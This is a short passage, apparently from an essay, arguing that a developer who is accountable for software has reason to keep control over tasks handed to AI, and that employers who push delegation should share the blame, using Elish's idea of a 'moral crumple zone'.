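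Professionals' preferences raise a different problem, because other people depend on their work. A developer who loves writing code has a fair claim to some say over her job, but customers also have an interest in whether the software works. She has a stronger reason to be reluctant to let AI act on tasks she is accountable for, because she needs enough control to prevent failures she will be blamed for. An employer who wants her to hand over the work has to take on the blame as well, or she will end up in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for failures she had little control over.
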